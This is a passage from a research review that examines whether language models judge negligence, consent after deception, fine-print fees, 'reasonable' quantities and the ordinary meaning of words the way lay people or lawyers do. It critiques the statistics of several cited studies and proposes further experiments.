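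It can be hard to tell whether people are angry that a company weighed safety against cost or that it did so badly. In 1999, for example, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over a fire in a Chevrolet Malibu. Moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. In an internal memo, General Motors had put the benefit at only about $2.20 because it valued a life at $200,000. Using a more defensible $7 million, Viscusi gets a benefit of $77 per car. The jurors complained that the company treated people as statistics, but a cost-benefit analysis with Viscusi's figure would also have favored moving the tank.

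The experiments on models and negligence cannot show whether models share this hostility. In every version of the lawsuits that Jaeger wrote and Arbel later gave to models, the company had studied the figures before deciding against the precaution, so if the analysis made the company look worse, it did so equally in all of them. The chance of getting caught did not vary either, and Rizner and Krzus asked only about contracts. None of this work shows how a model would set punitive damages for a hidden offence or for a carmaker that did a cost-benefit analysis.

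Both questions would be easy to test. A researcher could rewrite the hospital case and ask a model to set punitive damages in fresh sessions. A model that follows economic theory would award about 25 times as much when the hospital pays in 1 case out of 100 as when it pays in 1 out of 5, while one that reacts like the Phoenix jurors would award roughly the same amount in both. The carmaker's case would need a version in which the company knows the risk but does no cost-benefit analysis, to separate the model's reaction to the company's knowledge from its reaction to the calculation.

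### Right answers and preferences

Outside law, economists have tested models on a wider range of decisions. They call people rational if their beliefs follow the laws of probability and their choices are consistent with each other. This definition doesn't restrict what people may want, so someone who gives away half their income can be rational.

Economic theory treats a shopper's choices as irrational if they contradict each other. Suppose apples and loaves cost $1 each, and a shopper spends $10 on 8 apples and 2 loaves when 3 apples and 6 loaves would have cost $9. Later, the price of loaves rises to $2, and the shopper spends $15 on 3 apples and 6 loaves when 8 apples and 2 loaves would have cost $12. The shopper rejected the cheaper basket both times, so the two choices imply opposite preferences. In 2023 Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo was more rational in this sense than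 people in several kinds of individual choice, as Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. Its choices also varied less than people's.

Bini and colleagues ran a broader comparison on twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, using classic experiments that reveal human biases. One experiment begins with a gift of $1,000 and a choice between a sure $500 more and a coin toss to gain $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the sure $500. Another begins with a gift of $2,000 and a choice between losing $500 for certain and a coin toss to lose $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the coin toss. But in both cases the sure option leaves them with $1,500, and the coin toss with either $1,000 or $2,000. Either choice is reasonable alone, but switching between them violates expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk.

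On six such questions about preferences, newer and larger models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one question, the newer but small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On ten questions about beliefs, which have correct answers, newer and larger models instead answered more as economic theory prescribes. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, the newer Gemini 1.5 Flash got five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten.

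These tests had only six and ten questions, and the models may have seen the famous puzzles in training, but two longer tasks gave similar results. In one, models forecast a series in which each number depends partly on the last and partly on chance. If the average is zero and half of each value carries over, the best forecast after 40 is 20. People tend to expect too much to carry over, and so did the smaller models, while the larger ones expected close to the right amount. In the other task, models decided how much to invest after seeing charts of share prices. Here the larger models were more human-like, since visually striking parts of the charts influenced them more.

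Bini and colleagues suspect that more data and computing power help models get facts right, while training on human feedback makes their preferences more like people's. Telling a model to think like a rational investor made its answers modestly more rational on both kinds of question.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. A player who cares only about money should accept an offer of $1, but people often reject offers they consider unfair. Fairness is a preference, so rejecting $1 is not a mistake for someone who values fairness more than the dollar. Bini and colleagues cite Mei and colleagues (2024), who found human-like traits in how GPT-4 plays games, and Cook and colleagues (2025), who found that models dislike unequal divisions of money, though interventions can change this preference. So the models in these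 studies did not act like the purely selfish player of simple economic theory.

Bini and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, whose preferences may not predict those of later models. The 2025 models in the breach study agreed on when breach was profitable, which fits the trend towards correct answers. But they did not all come closer to people's views on whether to break the contract. If training on human feedback simply made models share popular morals, GPT-5 should have recommended breach less consistently. Different companies may train their models to weigh promises and profit differently, or the models may interpret the adviser's role differently.

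## Do models judge deception and fine print as consumers do or as lawyers do?

When one side lies to get an agreement, lay people and lawyers often disagree about whether the other side agreed to anything. Arbel repeated two published experiments on deception with eight models and concluded that models, at least when they play personas, "speak in lay registers". The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because lawyers would have given the same answers on several of the measures.

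### A camera sold as a bicycle

Suppose a man wants reward points for a trip to Europe. He will buy almost anything that earns them, because he plans to give the item to charity. In one version, the clerk tells him that the camera he is ordering is a bicycle. In another, the clerk describes the item honestly but falsely claims that it earns points. The second lie ruins his plan, while the first hardly affects it.

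In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) gave 604 people one version each of either this story or one of two similar ones. In one of the others, Brett volunteers for a medical examination in front of students because he wants to be useful. The professor lies to him about either which part of his body the examination will cover or whether the students will learn anything new. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the deceived person consented and how much the truth mattered to that person.

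They thought the lie about the points mattered more than the lie about the item (6.31 against 5.46, in the averages Arbel quotes). Yet they saw more consent after the lie about the points (4.72 against 3.68). The pattern was the same in the stories about the medical examination and a tattoo.

Sommers explains this by what the lie is about. People think a lie about the nature of the act destroys consent, but they mostly think consent survives a lie about some other feature, even when that feature was the victim's whole reason for agreeing. In another of Sommers's experiments, which fits this account, participants rated a woman's consent to sex at 26 out of 100 when the man was secretly her boyfriend's twin, but at 79 when he had lied about being married.

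The explanation needs a way to identify what is essential to an act without relying on judgments about consent. Otherwise "essential" may just mean "the kind of thing that destroys consent when people lie about it", which would make the explanation circular. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) tries to avoid this problem.

### The same lies, put to eight models

Arbel wrote 202 personas and randomly assigned each to one of the two lies in the shopping story. Eight models played every persona, which gave 1,616 judgments, and Arbel repeated the experiment without personas. The table compares the persona results with people's. Arbel calculated the differences from unrounded averages.

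| | Lie about the item | Lie about the points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much it mattered, people | 5.46 | 6.31 | 0.85 |
| How much it mattered, models | 5.00 | 6.41 | 1.40 |
| Consent, people | 3.68 | 4.72 | 1.04 |
| Consent, models | 2.08 | 2.42 | 0.35 |

The models' averages moved in the same direction as people's on both questions. Seven of the eight models rated consent higher after the lie about the points, and seven of the eight rated this lie as more important. If each model had an even chance of agreeing with people on a given question, seven or more would agree about 3.5% of the time. That figure assumes the models are independent, but models trained on much of the same text may give similar answers.

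The exceptions look more like noise than disagreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Chat each showed the pattern under one kind of prompt but not the other, and where Gemini's consent rating moved in the opposite direction, the change was only 0.10 points.

The sizes of the differences match less well. The models exaggerated how much more the lie about the points mattered, and their difference in consent was only a third as large as people's. Grok-4-Fast came closest to people on the two differences together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was furthest from them, mainly because it exaggerated the difference in importance.

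People and models differed most in their overall ratings of consent. People's average was slightly below the scale's midpoint of 4 after the lie about the item and above it after the lie about the points. The models' averages were close to the bottom of the scale after both lies. This may also explain part of the small difference between the models' two averages, since a scale that starts at 1 leaves little room below 2.08.

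Arbel suspects that post-training makes models reluctant to see consent where somebody has been deceived, but calls this speculative. Personas did not remove the reluctance, but they made the importance ratings less extreme. The share of 7s among ratings for the lie about the points fell from about 73% without personas to about 42% with them.

Neither version of the story has an honest clerk. A third version, in which the man gets exactly what the clerk promised, would show whether models rate consent low in general or only after a lie.

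### Does the pattern contradict legal doctrine?

Arbel writes that legal doctrine "would predict the opposite" of what people said, because a lie that matters more to the victim should undermine consent more. On this view, a model that had learned only from legal texts would report less consent after the lie about the points, so the replication suggests that models learned from how ordinary people talk.

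Arbel cites Sommers for this account of doctrine. Sommers does describe a standard legal view that a lie about something important to the decision cancels consent. As one court put it, "consent obtained on the basis of deception is no consent at all". But Sommers also describes many cases in which courts have decided otherwise, and a second doctrine that matches the lay pattern.

That doctrine distinguishes fraud in the factum, a lie about the act itself, from fraud in the inducement, a lie about a reason for agreeing to it. According to the criminal law textbook by Perkins and Boyce, which Sommers quotes, the law recognises no consent after fraud in the factum, because what happened is not what the victim agreed to, but consent after fraud in the inducement is as effective as any other. By that test, a man who agreed to a bicycle but got a camera has not consented, while a man who got the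 right item without the points has.

Two New York cases that Sommers recounts show how much can depend on the distinction. In 1888 a court upheld the kidnapping conviction of John De Leon, who had lured a young woman onto a ship to Panama by promising her a job as a governess, when he meant to put her to work in a brothel. Two years later, in *People v. Fitzpatrick*, a young man boarded a ship to Mexico after being promised railway work at $35 a month, but the pay was really one Mexican dollar. The court called this "a shabby trick, but not a crime". Sommers presents the cases as inconsistent, and they are if any important lie cancels consent. They are easier to reconcile if a lie about the work itself cancels consent but a lie about only the pay does not.

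Sommers writes that lay intuition "roughly tracks the factum/inducement distinction", but does not claim that it fits all the case law. Legal scholars have attacked the distinction for decades because nobody has found a principled way to draw it. But a model's training data could have included textbooks and judgments that use the distinction, articles that attack it, and Sommers's article reporting the finding about lay intuition.

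Arbel's own footnotes support the same conclusion. One cites the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts* for the rule that consent is ineffective if it rests on a lie about the "essential character" of the conduct. It also cites a contract-law rule under which a victim may be able to cancel a contract after any fraudulent lie. The contract rule would treat the two versions of the shopping story alike. Neither rule implies that the lie about the item leaves more consent.

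Some philosophers argue that consent exists to let people live by their own priorities, which implies that the lies that matter most to the victim should undermine consent the most. The human results therefore contradict this theory more clearly than they contradict the law.

The experiment cannot show whether models learned the pattern from legal texts or from everyday writing. Sommers suggests that judges may have drawn the distinction partly because they share the lay intuition. If so, both kinds of writing would contain it.

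Cases where lay people and the standard legal view disagree are a better test. Sommers's main finding, across more than two dozen stories, is that most people think a deceived person has still consented, though they mostly deny that someone who is threatened or very drunk has consented. In the shopping story, the models' low ratings are closer to the standard legal view than to lay people's judgments. But if post-training causes those ratings, they may reflect disapproval of lying rather than the legal view.

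Medical research would make a useful test, because lay people are more forgiving of deception there than the law is. Under American federal rules, researchers who plan to deceive their subjects must ask for a waiver of the usual consent requirements. A researcher could give models a story about a volunteer who joins a study because of a lie, and ask whether the volunteer consented. Asking the same question about the same story without the lie would show how much the deception changed their answers.

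### A fee in the small print

The other experiment has answers from both lay and legally trained people. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) describe William, who buys a car and signs up for a payment plan called "Frank's No Fee Financing". The salesperson tells him there are no fees, and he signs the contract without reading it. The contract sets a fee of $2.99 for every payment, which adds up to several hundred dollars over five years. William would not have joined the plan if he had known about the fee.

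Furth-Matzkin and Sommers asked 57 lay people and 57 legally trained people to rate their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The percentages show how many agreed somewhat or strongly.

| Statement | Lay people | Legally trained people |
|---|---|---|
| A court would probably make William pay | 5.65 (84%) | 4.35 (51%) |
| William consented to the fees | 4.77 (62%) | 3.51 (38%) |
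| It is fair to make him pay | 3.26 (32%) | 2.79 (21%) |

Lay people thought the fee was unfair but expected a court to enforce it. Legally trained people were much less sure that a court would, and thought there was less consent. The two groups did not differ significantly in how fair they thought the fee was.

Furth-Matzkin and Sommers call lay people "contract formalists" because they treat the signed text as final, whatever the seller said beforehand. Formalism means something different for a judge, who is a formalist if he or she decides by the stated law alone. Such a judge would have to apply the law of fraud, which often favours William. Courts generally let victims of fraud prove what the seller told them even if the contract contradicts it, and all fifty states have statutes against deceptive business practices. William's story comes from a case that the Federal Trade Commission,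 the American consumer protection agency, brought in 2015. The company refunded $1.5 million and waived another $1 million in fees.

But William would not be certain to win. In *Davis v. G. N. Mortgage Corporation* (2005), a loan officer had told borrowers that the penalty for repaying early would last two years, but the contract set it at five years. A federal appeals court held them to the contract because they should have read it. Given decisions like that, it's not surprising that half of the legally trained group expected William to lose as well.

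### Who were the lawyers?

Furth-Matzkin and Sommers recruited the legally trained group during alumni reunions at Harvard and Yale law schools in 2017. Law students made up 61% of the group and lawyers 39%, and 86% of the group came from Harvard. In the abstract of the version published in 2020, they use the broad label "legally trained respondents".

Arbel's main text describes the group behind the professional benchmark as "legal professionals" from Harvard and Yale, not all of them practising. A footnote describes them as 92 clerks working in California courts. The footnote also gives 423 participants in the replication, 43 of them lawyers, while the main text gives 127 simulated respondents. The 2019 account of the experiment does not mention the clerks, so it is unclear which group supplied the benchmark. The difference could matter because a court clerk has probably seen more consumer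 disputes end badly for the consumer than a second-year student has.

### Whose voice do the models have?

Arbel gave William's story to the eight models, with and without personas, and compared their average ratings with those of the two human groups. Every model rated enforcement by a court highest, then consent, then fairness. Lay people give the same order, but so do legally trained people, as Arbel acknowledges. The ranking therefore shows that the models followed the story sensibly, but not which group they judge like.

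Arbel also reports that 23 of the 24 average ratings (three for each model) fell within one standard deviation of the lay average. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread, was about two points for lay answers to these questions. The legally trained group's averages also fell within that range on all three questions, so this result, too, does not show that the models judge more like lay people than like lawyers.

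A more direct comparison is the straight-line distance between sets of three averages, which puts the lay and legally trained groups about 1.9 points apart. With personas, five of the eight models were closer to lay people, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium (the closest to people on carelessness) were closer to the legally trained group. Eight coin tosses would produce five or more heads about 36% of the time, so the count is very weak evidence that models judge like lay people.

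The separate questions are more informative. Lay people and the legally trained group differed most in what they expected a court to do, and on that question the models' average was close to the lay average. This is the best evidence for Arbel's conclusion. The models fell about midway between the two groups on consent. They rated fairness significantly lower than lay people did, which put them closer to the legally trained group.

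But the fairness result is not good evidence that the models judge like lawyers, because the two human groups barely differed on that question. The models may be harsher about deception than lay people are, as they seem to be in the shopping story. Their caution as assistants would explain that at least as well as legal thinking would.

Personas moved the models somewhat closer to lay people, by about 0.3 points on each question. The average change in distance was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Six of the eight models moved in that direction, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.145). Distance from the legally trained group did not change significantly.

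The count of five in eight comes from sessions in which the models played personas, so it cannot support Arbel's claim that models do not "by default" talk like law school graduates in this kind of case. It does not show how they answer a user who simply asks about a hidden fee. Personas moved the models' answers closer to those of lay people, so without them the answers were further away.

### A sharper test of contract formalism

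Arbel's replication of the fee experiment did not vary the story, so it had to rely on calibration. Another experiment by Furth-Matzkin and Sommers avoids that problem by using three versions of several stories, including one about a car loan. They combined five ratings into a measure of how far the buyer was bound to pay the fee. The table gives the averages for people who read the car loan story first.

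| What the salesperson said | What the contract said | How far the buyer was bound, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| There are no fees | There is a fee | 4.04 |
| Nothing about fees | There is a fee | 4.34 |
| There are no fees | Nothing about fees | 2.05 |

The salesperson's lie made no significant difference when the contract contained the fee. Removing the fee from the contract made a large difference, even though the buyer had not read the contract in either case.

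These versions would separate lay formalism from the law of fraud much better than William's story alone. Only the differences between a model's own ratings would matter. A model that shares the lay view should give similar ratings in the top two rows, while one that applies the law of fraud should rate the buyer as much less bound when the salesperson lied.

Researchers could similarly test whether models predict what consumers say they would do. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers asked 100 people how they would react in the buyer's place. When the contract contained the fee, 73% said they would just pay and 10% mentioned legal action, compared with 15% and 57% when it did not. A model that gives the usual advice to complain or consult a lawyer in both versions would poorly predict how many victims come forward. Wilkinson-Ryan (2025) provides newer human answers for comparison, from a survey of what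 people find misleading in three familiar consumer transactions.

Lay judgments about fine print partly reflect a mistake about the law. When Furth-Matzkin and Sommers told people about the statutes against deceptive business practices, they became less sure that such fees were binding, though they did not entirely stop treating the contract as final. Models' training data probably covered those statutes, and Arbel's persona prompts told the models to simulate a character's knowledge as well as values. A model that plays Mary Alvarez well should therefore predict that William will lose until someone explains the law to her, and then revise its answer about as much as real people do.

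## Do models put the same numbers on "reasonable" as ordinary people?

Many legal disputes depend on a quantity. If a contract offer has no deadline, the other side has a reasonable number of days to accept it, and a landlord must give reasonable notice before coming in to fix a tap. Patel and colleagues asked people and models for 25 such numbers. Knowing how people arrive at a reasonable number makes the results easier to interpret.

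### Between the average and the ideal

Tobia's *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018) tested whether "reasonable" means what is usual or what is best. In the experiment closest to law, 217 people considered 13 quantities, including the number of weeks somebody waits for a criminal trial. One group estimated the average wait at 17.1 weeks, and another put the ideal wait at 6.9 weeks. A third group put the reasonable wait at 11.0 weeks, and a fourth, asked to imagine judging in a legal setting, put the "legally reasonable" wait at 9.6 weeks.

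The legally reasonable number fell between the average and the ideal for 11 of the 13 quantities. Only about a third would fall there by chance. Tobia concludes that reasonableness is partly a judgment about what is common and partly a judgment about what is good.

For 12 of the 13 quantities, the legally reasonable number fell on the side of the average ideal nearer to what people thought was usual. If people thought only about ideals, disagreed about them, and split the difference, it should have fallen on either side about equally often. The experiment cannot show that any one person blends the usual and the ideal, though, because each participant answered only one kind of question.

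In *The Nature of Reasonableness* (2025), Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues repeated the test with 2,351 people in ten countries. They used 33 quantities, some legal and some everyday, such as hours of television a day, and compared the medians (the middle answers when all the answers are in order). In nine countries, the legally reasonable median fell between the average and the ideal, or equalled one of them, for at least 85% of the quantities. In India it did so for only 30%. Some participants there may have misunderstood the questions, because other Indian answers were also odd. For example, the ideal share of schoolchildren who are bullied came out higher than the average share.

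Counting ties as successes is generous. Without them, Lithuania's success rate falls from 100% to 48.5% and India's falls to zero, although the other countries' rates stay above 50%.

The numbers varied a lot between countries. Participants in Italy put the reasonable number of loud events a year at a football field near people's homes at 20, and those in the United States put it at 10. The Italians also gave higher figures for the average (30 against 12) and the ideal (12 against 6). In both countries the reasonable number fell between the ideal and the average, so people can judge in the same way and still disagree about the number. Tobia and colleagues recruited participants differently in each country, and warn against treating such gaps as differences in national attitudes.

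Legal scholars seem to agree with the hybrid view. Tobia and colleagues cite a survey of more than 600 American law professors, in which 84% said that legal judgments of reasonableness should consider what is ordinary or customary, 70% what is good, and only 40% what is efficient.

### Twenty-five quantities and 26 models

Patel and colleagues took Tobia's 13 legal quantities and added 12 more, such as how many minutes a police traffic stop should last. They recruited 500 people online. About half said what quantities would be reasonable and the rest said what would be ideal, so the comparison with models uses answers from roughly 250 people.

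The 26 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, and the newest dated from 2025. Each model answered every question 20 times, for up to 520 answers per question. The models got the same instructions as the people, but were also told to reply with only a number and no reasoning. Neither the people nor the models read facts about a particular case. The study measures calibration and spread, but not directional agreement, because no facts were changed.

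For each question, Patel and colleagues compared the two sets of answers with three statistical tests:

- The Brown–Forsythe test compares spread. It measures how far each answer is from its own group's median, and checks whether those distances are typically larger for people or for models.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distributions. For any cut-off, such as $100 an hour for a charity's lawyer, a certain share of people and a certain share of model answers fall at or below it. The test finds the cut-off where the two shares differ most. For lawyers' fees, the largest gap was 75 percentage points.
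- The Brunner–Munzel test compares direction. It estimates how often a randomly chosen model answer is higher than a randomly chosen person's, counting ties as half. A result of 50% means that neither tends to be higher. For lawyers' fees, the result was 94%.

Running each test 25 times makes false positives likely, so Patel and colleagues set a stricter threshold for significance. Even so, the spread of answers differed significantly on 20 questions, the distribution on 23 and the direction on 19. Only two questions showed no significant difference on any test: how many weeks late a building project may finish, and how many inappropriate comments a co-worker may make before someone should report them.

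Yet Patel and colleagues conclude that models broadly track people's judgments of what is reasonable.

### Significant differences, similar answers

A significant difference can still be small. The gap between the distributions reached 50 percentage points on only four questions. The model's answer was higher in more than 80% of pairs, or in fewer than 20%, on only four questions as well.

When asked about a landlord's notice, the models almost always answered 24 hours. If all their answers were exactly 24, the published test results imply that about 8% of people gave a shorter time, 48% gave 24 hours and 44% gave a longer time. The median person therefore agreed with the models, but all three tests found a significant difference because people gave longer times far more often than the models did.

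The tests also overstate how certain the differences are. They treat about 500 model answers as independent observations, although each model gave 20 of them and repeated answers from the same model add little information. The largest differences would probably remain statistically significant after correcting for this, but some of the small ones might not.

The favourable verdict also has a weakness, because Patel and colleagues did not decide beforehand how close the answers had to be. They rely on the shape of the plotted distributions and an overall impression, and write that the models' median was never "wildly divergent" from people's. That is hard to reconcile with the question on immigration detention, where the models' median was nine times as high. On the other six questions for which they quote both medians, the larger is at most three times the smaller. An error of that size may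 not matter for a rough idea of people's views, but it would matter in a dispute over whether a former employee must stay out of the industry for six months or twelve.

### Do models favour governments and companies?

The table shows those seven questions. The last column gives the result of the Brunner–Munzel test.

| Reasonable quantity | People's median | Models' median | How often the model's answer is higher |
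|---|---|---|---|
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days | 94% |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 79% |
| Police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 66% |
| GPS tracking of a suspect's car without a warrant | 1 week | 2 weeks | 62% |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% | 17% |
| Chance that a polluting company will pollute again | 50% | 30% | 29% |
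| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months | 78% |

The unit for GPS tracking is uncertain but is probably weeks, because participants had to enter their answers in weeks. The statistical tables are also labeled in weeks, but the written results give the medians as 1 and 2 days.

Patel and colleagues report that models tend to allow the government more time to detain, track and prosecute people, and tend to be easier on companies. The researchers call this preliminary because they did not design the questions to detect such leanings.

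Other answers in the same study show the opposite pattern. Models set a lower price than people did for a permit to demonstrate in a public park, which favours protesters over the city. They also accepted fewer data breaches at technology companies, and smaller unexpected costs on a $10,000 building contract, than people did. Models favoured the government on four of the five questions that most clearly set it against an individual, but their answers about businesses are more mixed than they appear in the table.

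The pattern also differs from earlier studies in which chatbots gave left-leaning answers. Patel and colleagues suggest this is because their questions were less obviously political. They did not ask about participants' politics, and note that their human sample may lean left, which would make the models look more conservative by comparison.

### Are the models reciting the law?

The largest gap in the table may have another explanation, since a model that answers 90 days could be stating the law rather than favoring the government. The U.S. Code's section *Detention and removal of aliens ordered removed* (2019) gives the government 90 days to remove an immigrant once a removal order takes effect. The Supreme Court noted in *Johnson v. Guzman Chavez* that "detention is mandatory" during that period.

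The wording of the question makes this more likely. Everyone had to give the "legally reasonable" quantity and imagine judging in a legal setting for a legal purpose. People read the same words, but few would have known about the removal period, and they were instructed not to consult outside sources. The models' training data very likely included the statute and many discussions of it.

The models' answers on detention varied widely, though. Their median absolute deviation was 60 days, so at least half were 60 days or more from the median of 90, at either 30 days or fewer or 150 days or more. Some of the long answers may also come from law, because the Supreme Court in *Zadvydas v. Davis* (2001) set six months as the presumptive limit for detention after the removal period. Answers of 30 days or fewer match neither limit. Legal knowledge probably explains part of the gap, and counting the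 answers at exactly 90 and 180 days would give a better idea of how much.

The models almost unanimously gave 24 hours as reasonable notice from a landlord. This looks even more like a recited rule, since California and Ohio presume by statute that 24 hours is reasonable, although Arizona requires two days. But many people without legal training give the same number. In the ten-country study, the American medians for average, ideal and legally reasonable notice were all 24 hours. A model could have learned that figure from a statute, a lease or a tenant's complaint, and the statutes may have helped make it customary.

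Legal rules are a poor explanation for the answers on safety spending and repeat polluters. No general rule sets the share of profits that carmakers should spend on safety, and estimating how likely a company is to pollute again means predicting its behavior rather than applying a rule.

The simplest check would be to ask the models the same question without the word "legally". Dropping the word made little difference to how long Tobia's participants thought somebody should wait for trial. If it lowered the models' answer on detention from 90 days to about 10, the legal framing would be the main cause of the gap. If the answer stayed at 90, the models might really have a higher threshold for reasonable detention than people do, or they might repeat the statute's figure whether or not the question mentions law.

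### The same method with different facts

Models might also combine the average and the ideal as people do, but start from different estimates of them. Tobia's participants guessed that charities pay lawyers $134 an hour on average, and that carmakers spend 12.8% of their profits on additional safety features. Most people have little reason to know either figure. If the models' training data suggest higher fees and lower safety spending, the same method would give a higher reasonable fee and a lower reasonable share of profits. Patel and colleagues found both differences. If this explanation is right, the lower safety figure would reflect a lower estimate of what carmakers spend rather than sympathy for them.

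There is some evidence that models mix averages and ideals. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models about 500 concepts, such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day. For each concept, they asked for the average value, the ideal value and simply a value. When asked simply for a value, the models tended to give one that was shifted from the average towards the ideal.

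They also invented an activity called glubbing, so that the models couldn't rely on anything they had already learned about it. A model saw 100 examples of how many hours people glub, which averaged about 45, along with grades. The model's own example shifted toward the times with better grades, even though nobody had asked it for a good value.

Sivaprasad and colleagues found that larger models and post-trained models were pulled more strongly towards the ideal. The models' ideals also often differed from people's, so even if models and people judged in the same way, they might still give different numbers, as with the Italian and American football fields.

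They did not ask for reasonable values, however, and Patel and colleagues did not ask models for averages or ideals. Nobody has yet shown that models follow Tobia's pattern for legal quantities. Asking the 26 models for all three values would show whether they do, and whether their answers differ from people's on what is usual or on what is right.

### One number for a flexible standard

Patel and colleagues argue that models sometimes treat a standard as a rule. They cite the landlord's 24 hours and four other questions, to which the models usually answered 5% of profits for safety, $50 for a demonstration permit, zero data breaches and a 12-month ban on working for competitors. Posner and Saran report something similar from their court case, in which GPT-5 applied South Dakota's flexible standard as uniformly as Wyoming's fixed rule.

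The permit is the clearest example, because at least half of the model answers were exactly $50, while the typical person's answer was $75 away from the human median. The data breaches are a weaker example, because at least half of the people also gave the same answer. Where a statute presumes that 24 hours' notice is enough, the landlord's standard is already close to a rule.

Repeating a number also does not show that the models are following a rule. A standard is flexible because the answer changes with the circumstances. A day's notice may be plenty for changing a smoke alarm but too little for a week of building work. The models answered the same question each time, with no circumstances to consider, so we cannot tell whether they would still say 24 hours if the landlord planned to replace the kitchen.

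The models' answers hide disagreement among people. Almost half of people wanted a landlord to give more than 24 hours' notice, but anyone who saw only the models' answers would not learn this, which is a serious problem for using models in place of a survey. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises the related concern that a judge who asks a model for the ordinary meaning of a word in a legal text implicitly assumes that there is one correct answer.

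Models' answers sometimes vary as much as people's or more. Patel and colleagues give the median absolute deviation for 22 of the questions, and it was smaller for models on 13, the same on four and larger on five. For immigration detention, it was 60 days for models and 8 for people. But the model figures pool 26 products from six companies, so they include differences between models. A single model asked the same question 20 times may vary far less.

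### Whose numbers are closest?

Patel and colleagues also compared the models with different groups of people. They put the answers to all 25 questions on a common scale and calculated the cosine similarity between the models' answers and each group's. Cosine similarity measures how alike two patterns of answers are, and identical patterns score 1.

| Group closer to the models | Comparison group | Average similarity | Cohen's d |
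|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 0.702 and 0.695 | 0.10 |
| White people | Everyone else | 0.702 and 0.686 | 0.22 |
| Aged 45 or over | Aged 18 to 44 | 0.706 and 0.691 | 0.20 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | Less education | 0.706 and 0.687 | 0.25 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread around them, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. With a d of 0.25, a randomly chosen pattern from the more educated group would be closer to the models than one from the less educated group about 57 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. For men and women, the figure would be about 53.

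All four differences are statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Patel and colleagues created thousands of artificial respondents for each group by drawing every answer separately from the real people's answers, then ran their tests on these artificial respondents. With enough draws, almost any difference becomes significant. The real sample had only about 250 people, roughly a quarter of them not white, so a new sample might give different results. However, the models from every company gave answers closer to those of the same groups.

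Patel and colleagues found significant differences between the human groups on only three individual questions, all about money. Men gave higher interest rates and permit prices than women, and people with a degree gave higher lawyers' fees than people without one. The models from every company gave lawyers' fees closer to those of people with degrees, perhaps only because both have a better idea of what lawyers charge.

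## Do models understand the words of statutes and contracts as ordinary speakers do?

Many legal disputes depend on what a word means, such as whether a bicycle is a "vehicle" or whether installing a trampoline is "landscaping". American judges usually begin with the ordinary meaning of a text, which is what its words mean to ordinary speakers. An economist can argue that jurors are wrong to ignore the cost of a precaution, but it is much harder to argue that ordinary speakers are wrong about an everyday word, because their understanding is what the judge is trying to find out. A model that interprets "vehicle" differently from ordinary speakers therefore gets its ordinary meaning wrong, however good the model's legal reasoning is.

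Chief Justice John Roberts suggested from the bench that the most useful way to determine ordinary meaning might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers, as Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) note in *Prompting from the bench*. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams (2024) illustrate the value of such a poll with a hypothetical judge who must decide whether a ban on vehicles covers bicycles. The judge has a good survey of local residents, but it is missing the page that shows whether 99% or 1% of them call a bicycle a vehicle. Judges of almost any interpretive school would want to see that page.

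### No vehicles in the park

The ban comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who asked in 1958 what a rule against taking vehicles into a park forbids. Such a rule plainly forbids cars, but Hart was less sure about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), Tobia asked Americans whether each of 25 objects is a vehicle. Engel and McAdams later asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was weaker than GPT-4 at the time, the same question. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for six of the objects.

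| Object | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 97% | 100% |
| Bicycle | 67% | 100% |
| Wheelchair | 51% | over 85% |
| Toy car | 30% | over 85% |
| Drone | 19% | over 85% |
| Crutches | 5% | 0% |

Probably only 73 people answered these questions, because all 25 percentages are exact multiples of 1/73. Scholars usually describe this as a survey of 2,835 people, but that number probably covers all the experiments in Tobia's article. With 73 people, the margin of error for the bicycle is about 11 percentage points either way.

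Engel and McAdams chose the weaker model because they wanted a spread of answers and worried that GPT-4 would too often give only the most likely one. They asked about each object 100 times, setting the model's randomness so that an answer with a 70% probability would come up about 70 times. They then tried three more prompts and used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare each set of results with Tobia's. A low p-value means that chance would rarely produce such a large difference.

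| What the model had to do | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the survey question | Too many firm answers | 0.005 |
| Define "vehicle", then answer | Even more firm answers | 0.002 |
| Guess the percentage of people who said yes | Nearly every average close to 50% | 0.002 |
| Guess how many said yes, from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all" | Roughly like people, but too inclusive | 0.28 |

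Engel and McAdams consider the last prompt a success and a proof of concept. They also warn that three sensible prompts gave unreliable results. They knew which prompt to keep only because they already had Tobia's survey, and a judge interpreting a word outside that survey would have no survey to check against.

The test is also easier to pass than it looks, because it compares the two lists of 25 percentages without checking which object each percentage belongs to. A model that swapped the figures for trucks and crutches would get the same p-value as one that assigned them correctly. The plotted answers show that GPT-3.5 Turbo did not make such mistakes. Its ratings were close to people's for the likelier vehicles, but too high for toy cars, drones and roller skates.

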